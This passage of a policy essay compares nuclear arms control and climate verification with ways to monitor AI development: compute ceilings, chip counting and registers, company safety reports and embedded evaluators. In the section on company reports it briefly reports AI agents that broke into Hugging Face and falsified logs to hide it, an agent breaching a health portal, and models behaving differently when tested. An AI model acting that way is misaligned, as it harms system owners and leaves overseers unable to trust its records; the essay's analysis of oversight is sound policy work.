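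The main objection is that algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, a ceiling of *C* operations allows, after *t* months, the ability that *C* × 2^(*t*/*h*) operations would have produced at the start. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that *h* was about eight months for language models, with a range of 5 to 14. At that rate, after two years a developer at the ceiling could build a model that would have needed eight times as much compute at the start. To hold ability constant, a ceiling of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10²⁵. Given the range, the right figure could be anywhere from 4 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵, and negotiators could not tell where it fell.

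A fixed ceiling would still slow progress. Epoch also found that the training compute of leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year. Combined with better algorithms, this means effective compute has grown about thirteenfold a year. If a ceiling stopped the growth in compute and algorithms improved as before, effective compute would grow just under threefold a year. Developers would probably put more effort into algorithms, although a ceiling might also slow that research if it limited large experiments.

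They could also build up whatever the treaty did not count, as both superpowers did when SALT limited launchers but not warheads. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it use more compute after training, while it works on a problem. They can also train a model on material that another model has generated. California's law counts later fine-tuning towards its 10²⁶ threshold, but there is no agreed rule for counting everything else that makes a model more capable.

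Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the ceiling regularly, and lower it when a model matches the previous best performance with less compute. The EU already lets the Commission change its threshold without new legislation. The Montreal Protocol is a precedent among states, since its parties can tighten the schedules for phasing out chemicals by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, without a new treaty. A treaty between Washington and Beijing could not use majority voting, but it could schedule yearly reductions that continue unless both sides agree to stop them. Whichever side wanted a looser limit would then have to negotiate for it.

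The starting level would be harder to settle. A ceiling above today's largest training runs would restrain nobody at first, making it shallow in Downs's sense. A ceiling at today's level would meet the same distrust as the Baruch Plan. Ceilings are most plausible when both sides are close to the limit, as the superpowers were at Vladivostok.

### Who reviews the pledge

Pledges avoid bargaining over a common number, but they depend on review. In an experiment published in 2016, Barrett and Dannenberg added a stage to their threshold game in which players graded one another, in imitation of the Paris process. The players set higher targets and pledged more, but their contributions rose little. Review may matter more for companies, which can lose customers or staff, than for laboratory players, who risk only a poor grade from strangers.

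Companies' record suggests that they keep pledges better when outsiders can see what they do. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November update to Bengio's assessment, cites research on how well companies had kept earlier voluntary promises. They did best on marking AI-generated content, which anyone can check for, and worst on protecting model weights, where only the company can inspect its own security. Part of the difference may be that good security is expensive.

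Anthropic's roadmap is an example of self-review. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building a method that would find ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It ran the comparison itself, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete in October, almost three months early. The result may well be right, but the policy did not require anyone else to confirm it.

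Anthropic's risk reports require outside review only if a model has reached the company's threshold for automated research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can also request a review. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They see an almost complete report and can publish their criticisms. METR has questioned the methods of one risk report while agreeing that the risk was low, according to TheZvi. Pledges need this kind of check, but Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval, and its executives usually decide whether the conditions for compulsory review are met.

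The Paris Agreement is a limited model because its expert reviewers may not judge whether a country's target is adequate. SaferAI and the Midas Project judge whether companies' promises are adequate, but only from public documents. The European Commission can inspect a company internally but has no general duty to publish what it finds. Six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 that provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

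Mathur reports that Amodei now wants legislation that goes beyond review, with mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations and regulators who can block a model's training or release. He also wants independent evaluators inside the companies. Such a law would remove Anthropic's fear of being the only American developer to pause. It would not bind Chinese developers, whose models are generally six to 12 months behind, so a pause under American law alone could last only about that long before the United States lost its lead.

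## Counting weapons, reporting emissions and monitoring AI

Arms inspectors check whether a country has kept to a ceiling mainly by counting objects themselves. Climate reviewers assess whether a government has met its own pledge mostly by checking its calculations of its emissions. Inspectors can get an exact count, but only if the other side lets them into guarded places. Climate reviewers can work from an office, but the error in the figures may be larger than the promised cut. Governments could try either method with AI, by having inspectors count chips or by having reviewers check company reports, which resemble emissions figures.

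### Counting missiles under New START

Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged databases twice a year, listing the locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers, and reported changes in between. For example, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left its factory at Votkinsk so that American satellites could watch for it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Every missile and heavy bomber also had a unique number. Inspectors could read the number at a base and look it up in the database, and a missile that was missing from the list or belonged elsewhere would be evidence of cheating.

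Satellites can see silos, bombers and submarines in port, and according to slides from the US State Department, neither side was allowed to interfere with the other's satellites. But satellites cannot see how many warheads a missile carries. To check that, each side could make up to ten inspections a year at sites with deployed weapons. It could make another eight at sites with only non-deployed weapons.

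The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how inspectors counted warheads. Each side gave the other a list of the warheads on each missile. At short notice, the inspectors picked one missile and compared it with the list. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

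Checking one missile per visit works because the host does not know which one the inspectors will choose. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and has secretly added warheads to a share *s* of them. If inspectors choose ten at random during a year, they find at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁰. That is about 10 per cent if the country has cheated on four missiles, about 50 per cent for 27 and about 89 per cent for 80. Inspectors would probably miss a small violation, but it would make little difference to the military balance. In the earlier example of two rivals, a 50 per cent chance of detection was enough to make cheating unprofitable.

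The START treaty allowed 28 inspections a year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argues that New START's 18 were equivalent because one visit could collect data that had previously required two. They also had to cover only 35 sites in Russia, compared with 70 in four former Soviet republics under START. By October of New START's second year, the United States had carried out 14 inspections and Russia 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

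### Accounting for nuclear material

IAEA inspectors have a harder job, because the nuclear material they measure can be a powder or a liquid as well as a solid object. A state declares how much it has and where. Inspectors check the declaration by weighing containers, analysing samples and measuring radiation, and use cameras and seals to watch the material between visits. For each part of a plant, they add what arrived to the opening stock, subtract what left, and compare the result with what is there. If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 290, it should have 510. If inspectors find 506, four kilograms are unaccounted for. Someone may have taken them, but they may also be stuck in the pipes, or the difference may come from measurement errors.

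To decide how much missing material matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, gives this as 8 kilograms of plutonium or uranium-233, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency should detect a loss in about the time a state would need to turn the material into a bomb component. This estimate cautiously assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process and made the other parts of the bomb. In practice, the IAEA aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

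This method works less well at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the error could be as much as 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore check such plants more often and rely heavily on cameras and seals. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), an arms control research centre at Uppsala University, reports that the agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year in more than 1,300 facilities.

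Careful accounting at declared plants does not reveal secret ones. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that inspectors looking for secret plants depend on tips from national intelligence agencies and on their own limited information. They can investigate suspicious sites much more easily in countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol. If they find a violation, the IAEA can report it to the UN Security Council but cannot punish the state (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*).

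### Calculating emissions

Governments cannot measure every source of emissions directly, so they calculate most of their emissions by multiplying the amount of an activity by an emission factor. A country that burns a million tonnes of hard coal, at about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, reports 2.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A country with a million dairy cows, each producing about 120 kilograms of methane a year, reports 120,000 tonnes of methane. The first figure is fairly reliable, because a tonne of carbon produces a fixed amount of carbon dioxide. The second could be wrong by 30 per cent or more, because a cow's methane depends on its breed and feed. If the percentage errors in the activity and the factor are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. An activity known to within 3 per cent and a factor known to within 4 per cent therefore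 give a result known to within 5 per cent.

An IPCC task force publishes the standard methods for estimating national emissions, with default emission factors for countries that have not measured their own. The Paris Agreement's rules require governments to use these methods, estimate the uncertainty and recalculate earlier years when they change a method. Developing countries that lack the capacity can apply some rules more loosely, and the poorest countries and small island states can decide how much to report. Expert reviewers check whether a country's inventory is complete and follows the methods, and recommend improvements. They cannot insist on visiting a power station, because the agreement requires the system to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive".

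A reviewer who checks only the method can miss an error in the underlying data. In 2015, revised Chinese statistics showed that the country had been burning up to 17 per cent more coal a year than it had reported. Estimates of coal emissions based on the old figures would have been too low even if the calculations were correct.

Air measurements provide an independent check on reported emissions. Scientists measure the concentration of a gas at several stations and use weather models to work out where it came from. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas banned under the Montreal Protocol, were rising when they should have been close to zero. Others traced about half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. Also in 2018, Ramón Alvarez and colleagues used ground and aircraft measurements to estimate that the American oil and gas industry was leaking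 about 60 per cent more methane than the official inventory showed. Carbon dioxide is harder to check this way, because plants and oceans absorb and release far more of it than people emit.

### Which changes each method can detect

Suppose a country reports emissions of 1,000 million tonnes, with an uncertainty of 5 per cent (50 million tonnes), and pledges a 2 per cent cut (20 million tonnes). If the following year's error is independent of the first, the uncertainty in the difference is about 70 million tonnes. A reported cut of 20 million tonnes could therefore be anything from a real cut of 90 million to a rise of 50 million.

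Consistent methods reduce this problem. If a country uses the same emission factor in both years and it is 5 per cent too high, both totals are too high by the same proportion and the 2 per cent cut is real. This is why the rules require governments to recalculate earlier years when their methods change. Reviewers can also be more confident about large changes. A cut of 200 million tonnes over ten years would be visible despite an error of 50 million. But a government that wanted to cheat could let its errors grow in its favour, and reviewers without independent measurements might not notice.

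A warhead count has no such margin of error. Two inspectors looking at the same missile will agree on whether it carries four warheads or five. But an inspector has to stand next to the missile, on a base where the host country keeps other secrets, and the count covers only the missile the inspectors chose.

| Method | What checkers examine | Main source of error | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
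| New START | Missiles, bombers and the warheads on a sample of missiles | Violations outside the sample | Military bases |
| IAEA safeguards | Quantities of nuclear material | Measurement errors and secret sites | Mostly civilian plants |
| Emissions inventories | Governments' calculations | Activity data and emission factors | None |
| Atmospheric measurement | Gas concentrations | Natural sources and weather models | None, if stations are close enough |

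### Counting chips

The closest AI counterpart to a missile is a specialised chip, and the number needed for a training run is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer wants to carry out 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, but the run uses only 35 per cent of that speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Each chip then completes about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations, and the run needs about 37,000 chips. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the data centre needs about 50 megawatts, and a site that size is hard to hide.

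If better algorithms reduce the operations needed threefold each year, close to the recent rate for language models, a developer can get the same result two years later with a ninth of the chips, or about 4,100. These would need about 6 megawatts, an ordinary amount for a data centre. Faster chips would reduce the number further. A developer willing to take a year instead of 90 days would need only about 1,000 chips. Inspectors could still count chips exactly, but the count would become a less and less useful measure of the danger.

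Kamel therefore expects any "significant quantity" of compute to keep changing, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics and engineering that have changed little in decades. Lowering the limit on compute would add to the inspectors' work, since many more sites have 4,000 chips than 37,000. A developer might also spread a run across several small sites. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume this will be possible with little loss of efficiency, so their proposals cover small data centres as well as large ones.

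The IAEA's detection-time goal also applies to AI training. An annual inspection could miss a 90-day training run. Inspectors would have to visit at least every few weeks or leave instruments on site, and they would need to find a violation before the developer could copy the finished weights elsewhere.

Chips are easiest to track before they reach a data centre, because few companies make them. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global register of chips, with a record of each change of owner and checks on buyers. It would work like New START's unique numbers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted an agreement that combines tracking chips with checking how their owners use them. They acknowledge that new ways of developing AI could weaken the agreement's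 limits. Both plans would have to account for the chips that companies have already bought.

A register shows where chips are but not whether they are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit has proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would later hand over a record of its training runs, and inspectors would repeat small parts of them to see whether the fingerprints matched.

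Inspectors could check a sample of chips, as they did with missiles. If 4,100 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre were running a forbidden training job, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them 88 per cent of the time. A developer would therefore find it hard to hide a run in a data centre under inspection, provided it could not tamper with the fingerprints. Hiding the run would be easier on 4,100 unregistered chips.

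### What nuclear verification suggests for AI

Baker's study of nuclear verification examines agreements on the spread of nuclear weapons, the American and Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests. He finds that the strongest widely used verification system in each area has had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors missed secret nuclear sites. This is encouraging, but only a few serious violations are known to have been attempted, and a successful one might still be unknown.

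He concludes that the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI chips could be reduced to ones that states have already managed with nuclear weapons. Companies might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the superpowers disclosed the locations of their nuclear bases. By his rough calculation, inspecting the data centres used for the largest training runs would cost about as much as the IAEA's inspections, or less. Governments would first have to develop secure and affordable ways of checking chips. They would also need a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly in a crisis. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected medium-range missiles before the more important long-range ones.

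Baker assumes that the dangerous activity will continue to need thousands of specialised chips and that ordinary chips will not offer a way round the rules. His conclusion weakens as the number of chips needed falls. His scheme would also check how a developer trained a model, not whether the model is safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) emphasises this second problem. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can validate, while researchers who study the inner workings of AI models do not yet have evidence that the whole field would accept. An agreement could therefore limit the size of training runs before anyone knew how to verify a ban on dangerous behaviour.

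*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that others can check. Researchers from China and the West published it in November through the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises the IDAIS meetings. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and conclude that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. They also want the US and China to develop methods that both trust. Other recent work gives an idea of what each approach could involve and how developed it is.

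| Approach | Example | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Inspectors visit laboratories, question staff and examine records | Usable now, but neither the United States nor China gives outside evaluators a legal right to follow a model's training |
| Proof-based | A developer proves mathematically that it followed a rule, without revealing the model | Works for narrow claims, but costs too much computing to cover a whole frontier training run |
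| Infrastructure-based | Devices in data centres record or restrict what the chips do | Parts exist, but no system is ready to police an international agreement |

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors use digital information and work on-site alongside a company's employees, examining equipment and asking about projects. It argues that these simple techniques, used together, would make it extremely difficult to carry out an unapproved training run unnoticed. This is plausible for a large company, where hundreds of people would know about the run. It is less plausible for a secret government project, whose existence the inspectors might not suspect.

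Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* makes a Chinese case for mathematical checks. Systems could produce records that nobody could alter undetected, showing which model a developer ran and what it did. Cryptography could then prove to an outsider that an event took place without disclosing the model's weights or data. These proofs would be valuable between rivals because neither would have to trust the other's inspectors. But proving that a declared training run obeyed the rules does not rule out undeclared runs, so inspectors would still need to look for undeclared chips, as the IAEA has to look for undeclared plants.

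Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on computation in data centres today, but that it would be possible after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would put simple verification devices in data centres and analyse the sensitive information in a separate centre that both sides had inspected. They think agreements to share knowledge of AI risks can already be verified, within political limits, but expect detailed rules on AI weapons to remain very difficult to verify even after five years. Their estimate for data centres dates from July 2025 and depends on governments paying for the work, so it is not a forecast that verification will be possible by 2030.

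### When inspection reveals too much

A country may refuse even a technically sound inspection, because inspectors who can see whether it is building forbidden weapons may also learn where its defences are weak. Their government could use that information to attack or to win an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states seldom limit their weapons by agreement.

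Their mathematical model sets two conditions for an agreement that relies on inspection. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, and it must reveal so little that the inspecting side would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it learned. An agreement is therefore possible only if the least openness needed to deter cheating is no more than the most the second condition allows. Suppose a state would be deterred from cheating only if its rival had at least a 50 per cent chance of catching it, but any inspections with more than a 30 per cent chance would show the rival how to destroy its air defences. No arrangement would then meet both conditions, even if both states wanted to stop arming.

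Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring carried no danger of exposure, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the parties could increase monitoring until it was good enough. Spies and satellites can make inspection unnecessary. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

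Coe and Vaynman also use the theory to explain why some limits are easier to inspect than others. Checking a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium requires visits to a few large plants, while checking a ban on turning these materials into bombs could require visits to many military bases, since the work is quick, needs little space and resembles ordinary explosives testing. Inspection is also less risky if civilian firms own the sites and no other secrets are kept there.

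The historical cases include Iraq in the 1990s, which obstructed inspections partly because it feared that the United States would use them to overthrow its government. The cases show that officials worried about exposure, but a government that opposes an agreement for other reasons also has an incentive to complain about spies. The theory is therefore more convincing about which weapons states chose to limit than about why so many negotiations failed.

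Data centres do well on some of these tests and badly on others. They are large commercial buildings, and counting their chips would reveal little that a rival could not estimate from satellite images and electricity use. But training and everyday use of AI look much alike from outside, so inspectors have to examine the computing work itself, which contains the secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how arms control becomes harder when a technology has both civilian and military uses. If the two uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors need more access, and if the technology is built into much of the economy and the armed forces, that access exposes more. AI has both problems, and Harack and colleagues also assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use the same kinds of systems for secret work.

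Inspection carries a greater danger of exposure for AI models than it did for missiles, because an inspector who examined a model might copy its weights, while an American inspector who counted Russian warheads could not take one away. A rival might learn almost as much from the training methods. The problem Coe and Vaynman describe is therefore mild for an agreement on the number of chips, more serious for one on the size of training runs, and severe for one that required inspectors to examine a model's inner workings.

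New START's covers suggest a way to reduce the problem, because they hid the warheads' shape while inspectors could still count them, which was all the inspectors needed to do. For AI, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* likewise suggests checking narrow claims while the developer keeps its weights and data secret. A device might report only whether a data centre had used more than a permitted number of operations in a single training run. Both governments would have to trust the device. The host might worry that it transmitted secrets, and the inspecting side might worry that the host had altered it. The designs would have to be open to both sides, and each might need to take randomly chosen devices apart.

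The problem varies with the countries involved and the purpose. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that a Chinese social media account linked to the state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become a way to contain China's technology. Chinese officials might therefore refuse even an inspection that was secure against theft, expecting Washington to use the findings to tighten export controls. The article recommends that each side aim only to learn what the other fears and is doing about it. This requires much less access, but it would not show whether either side had secretly trained a forbidden model.

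### Company reports as inventories

AI companies' safety frameworks are more like the pledges governments make under the Paris Agreement than like emissions reports, since they describe what a company intends to do. Test results and incident reports show what happened, so they are the counterparts of emissions inventories, but they are less complete. The Korea Times cites a finding by Concordia AI, a research group that studies AI safety in China, that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

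Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the country's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) found these commitments very similar to the Seoul commitments, with promises to test for severe threats and to be open about what models can do. Companies in both countries can still choose their own tests, so a "low" risk rating from one may not mean the same as a "low" from another.

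In principle, a company could calculate an inventory of incidents by multiplying how often people use a system by how often it does something dangerous. The second figure is hard to estimate. Suppose a company runs 3,000 tests in which its AI agent could break into another computer, and it never does so. By a standard statistical rule, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 divided by 3,000, or one in 1,000. If customers give the agent 10 million similar tasks a day, it could break into anywhere from zero to about 10,000 computers a day. This range is far wider than the 5 per cent uncertainty in the emissions example, even if the tests resemble real use and the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

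Incident reports record actual cases rather than estimates, but only those that somebody notices and decides to report. A company that reports 20 incidents may have worse systems than one that reports two, or it may look harder for incidents. Emissions inventories avoid some of this ambiguity because they cover sources that nobody measures directly. Incident reports would be more comparable if governments required them and defined what counts as an incident.

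Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, although some states do. The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to identify and fix safety problems but not to notify a regulator or meet a deadline. The lack of a federal reporting requirement also limits the planned channel between Washington and Beijing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to require reports from its own companies, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

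China's regulators have more direct powers. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, they can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public. These rules apply only to public services, so a model that a company uses only internally could escape them. Foreign governments also get no evidence of their own from a national regulator's inspections.

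AI systems can tamper with the records used to monitor them. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Emissions inventories don't have this problem, because their errors come from people and instruments. AI developers need logs that their systems cannot change, and outsiders need a way to check those logs.

Victims of break-ins by AI systems can provide a check similar to atmospheric measurement, as when Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Many other dangers cannot be detected this way. A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon leaves no trace until someone uses it, so outsiders can learn of the danger only by testing the model.

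Governments have few people and little money for such tests. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main American federal body for testing AI at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. Lee and Hedlin also doubt that any American agency would have enough computing power to run its own tests. Without it, officials could do little more than check whether a company's report was complete, much as expert reviewers do with an emissions inventory.

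## Private companies in arms control, climate policy and AI

Government testers depend on companies' reports because much of the testing still takes place inside the firms that develop the models, as Kumari finds in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Several of the analysts Hatz reviewed see the leading role of companies as a reason against an "IAEA for AI". They argue that nuclear and climate treaties bind states, but a few companies build, own and test frontier AI, so a treaty among states would not cover the people who make the decisions.

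Private contractors built American missiles, private utilities run many of the world's reactors, and oil companies, airlines and steelmakers produce much of the carbon dioxide that climate treaties aim to reduce. Treaties regulate these companies through the states where they operate. But the American government owned the missiles once contractors delivered them, and its own laboratories designed and tested the warheads. AI developers, by contrast, own the models they build, sell access to them and know more about their dangers than any government.

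### Inspectors in private nuclear plants

Under the NPT, each non-nuclear-weapon state signs an agreement with the IAEA that covers all the nuclear material in peaceful use on its territory, whoever owns it. The state then passes laws that require plant operators to keep records and admit inspectors. Japan's electricity companies, for example, are private, and IAEA inspectors visit their reactors under Japanese law. If a company refused to admit them, Japan would be in breach of its agreement, and the IAEA would take the matter up with the government.

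In the 1960s West German and Japanese companies at first resisted inspections because they feared that inspectors would pass their industrial secrets to American competitors, whose plants the treaty exempted. In response, President Lyndon Johnson offered in December 1967 to open American civilian plants to the IAEA as well. The agency's 1971 model agreement also limited routine inspections to selected points in a plant and required the agency to protect commercial secrets. An AI company would raise the same objection if inspectors visited it but not its rival, and inspecting both would address part of that objection.

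Under the INF Treaty, up to 30 Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived near Magna, Utah, from 1988 to 2001 and monitored what left a private plant where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile. Hercules had not signed the treaty, so the US government, which had, made the arrangements with the company. The inspectors only had to check outgoing loads. An AI evaluator needs much more access, because a model can be used without leaving the data centre.

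### The chemical industry and its inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sends inspectors to more private companies than any other arms treaty. It bans chemical weapons entirely, but many ordinary products are made from the same ingredients, so its inspectors have to visit commercial plants. Each member state must make the ban part of its criminal law, collect declarations from companies and set up a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

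The Chemical Weapons Convention counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and amount that fit that use. Nobody could check the purpose of every factory in the world, so the convention also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, according to their danger and how widely industry uses them.

| Category | Example | Yearly amount above which a plant must declare | Yearly amount above which inspectors may visit |
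|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Nearly any amount | Regular inspections; a state may hold one tonne in total |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne for most | 10 tonnes for most |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a poison gas in the First World War | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

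Inspectors give a commercial plant two to five days' notice. They tour the production units, compare the company's records with its declaration, and may ask for samples to test for listed chemicals. Under what the convention calls managed access, the host can cover equipment, lock away papers, switch off computer screens and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It must then try to settle the inspectors' remaining doubts in another way. Managed access also applies to challenge inspections, in which one member demands that the OPCW visit any site in another at very short notice. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

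The chemical industry helped design this system. Trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators during the 1980s, and companies opened plants for trial inspections. They wanted to separate their reputation from poison gas and to avoid rules written by diplomats unfamiliar with chemical plants. They also had export sales to protect, because members stopped trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members in 2000. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year.

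The ban cost these companies little, since almost none of them sold chemical weapons. Similarly, a rule against helping people to make biological weapons would take almost nothing from AI developers' revenue. A limit on how capable a model may become would affect their revenue more, because they sell capability. The chemical weapons ban is therefore an encouraging precedent for the first kind of rule but is little guide to the second.

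Random inspections alone would catch few violations. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW inspected about 240 of roughly 5,000 eligible commercial plants a year, so an average plant could expect an inspection about once every 20 years, though plants with more dangerous chemicals were inspected more often. Governments can also weaken inspections of their own companies. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on condition that no sample taken in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory, and Congress let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

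A proposal for similar inspections in biology failed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft that had taken six years to negotiate. Washington wanted to protect its military biodefence research, and American drug companies had opposed routine visits. A chemical manufacturer's secrets lie mostly in its processes, so a sample of its product reveals little, but a drug company's most valuable asset may be a strain of microbe, which an inspector could regrow from a few cells. Limits on quantity are also less useful in biology, because a small vial can be grown into a dangerous stock within weeks. Model weights resemble the microbe more than the chemical, because a thief needs to copy them only once.

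### Corporate climate pledges

Climate treaties also affect companies through national law. The European Union worked toward its Kyoto target partly by requiring thousands of power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Independent verifiers check the companies' figures, and a company without enough permits pays a fine of at least €100 for each tonne not covered.

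Beyond such laws, many companies have promised to reach net zero, cutting their emissions close to zero and removing the remainder from the air. In 2022 two European research groups, the NewClimate Institute and Carbon Market Watch, examined the pledges of 25 large companies. Taken literally, the pledges would have cut the companies' combined emissions by 100 per cent, but the companies' plans would have cut them by about 40 per cent. Many companies had left out emissions by suppliers and customers, or planned to pay others to cut emissions. The reviewers found "reasonable integrity" in only one pledge, by the shipping company Maersk. In 2024 the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks corporate targets, listed 239 companies, including Microsoft, that had promised to submit a target but missed the deadline.

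Joint climate pledges by insurers and banks proved fragile. Insurers formed a net-zero alliance in 2021, and many left in 2023 after Republican state officials in the United States suggested that it might break competition law. A similar alliance of banks closed in 2025, after its largest American members withdrew. Amodei's plan for AI companies raises the same legal problem, because rivals that agree to limit what they produce can look like a cartel.

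### Why AI developers are harder to bind

Governments are important customers of the companies they would regulate. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A government can demand safety tests as a condition of sale, but if it relies on a model for its own work, it also has a reason to keep that model available.

AI models and the people who train them can move more easily than a chemical plant. A model can be copied to another country overnight, and the people who can train the next one can change employers, as when former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. This mobility can also spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they had turned down. He writes that those companies then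 took more interest in the practice. Amodei is describing his own firm's success, but competition for staff does give AI researchers some influence that chemical factory workers lacked.

### What companies promised in 2026 and what followed

An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and in September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed a plan under a similar title. Each developer would give outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom some regulators station inside banks, and Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. Their governments would also seek an understanding with China and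 other authoritarian states.

Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk endorsed the call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, according to the Associated Press's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all* (2026).

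More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what such evaluations would need in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They say evaluators should keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Each company should admit several organisations, which should be open about their methods and the terms of their access.

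Anthropic began in October by admitting six staff from METR. It gave them laptops, offices and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessors, and agreed to let them publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). METR is the only organisation in the highest of three access tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need permission to publish.

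METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the study. To avoid helping other developers move faster, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know how strong the removed evidence seemed to METR, but they can't check it.

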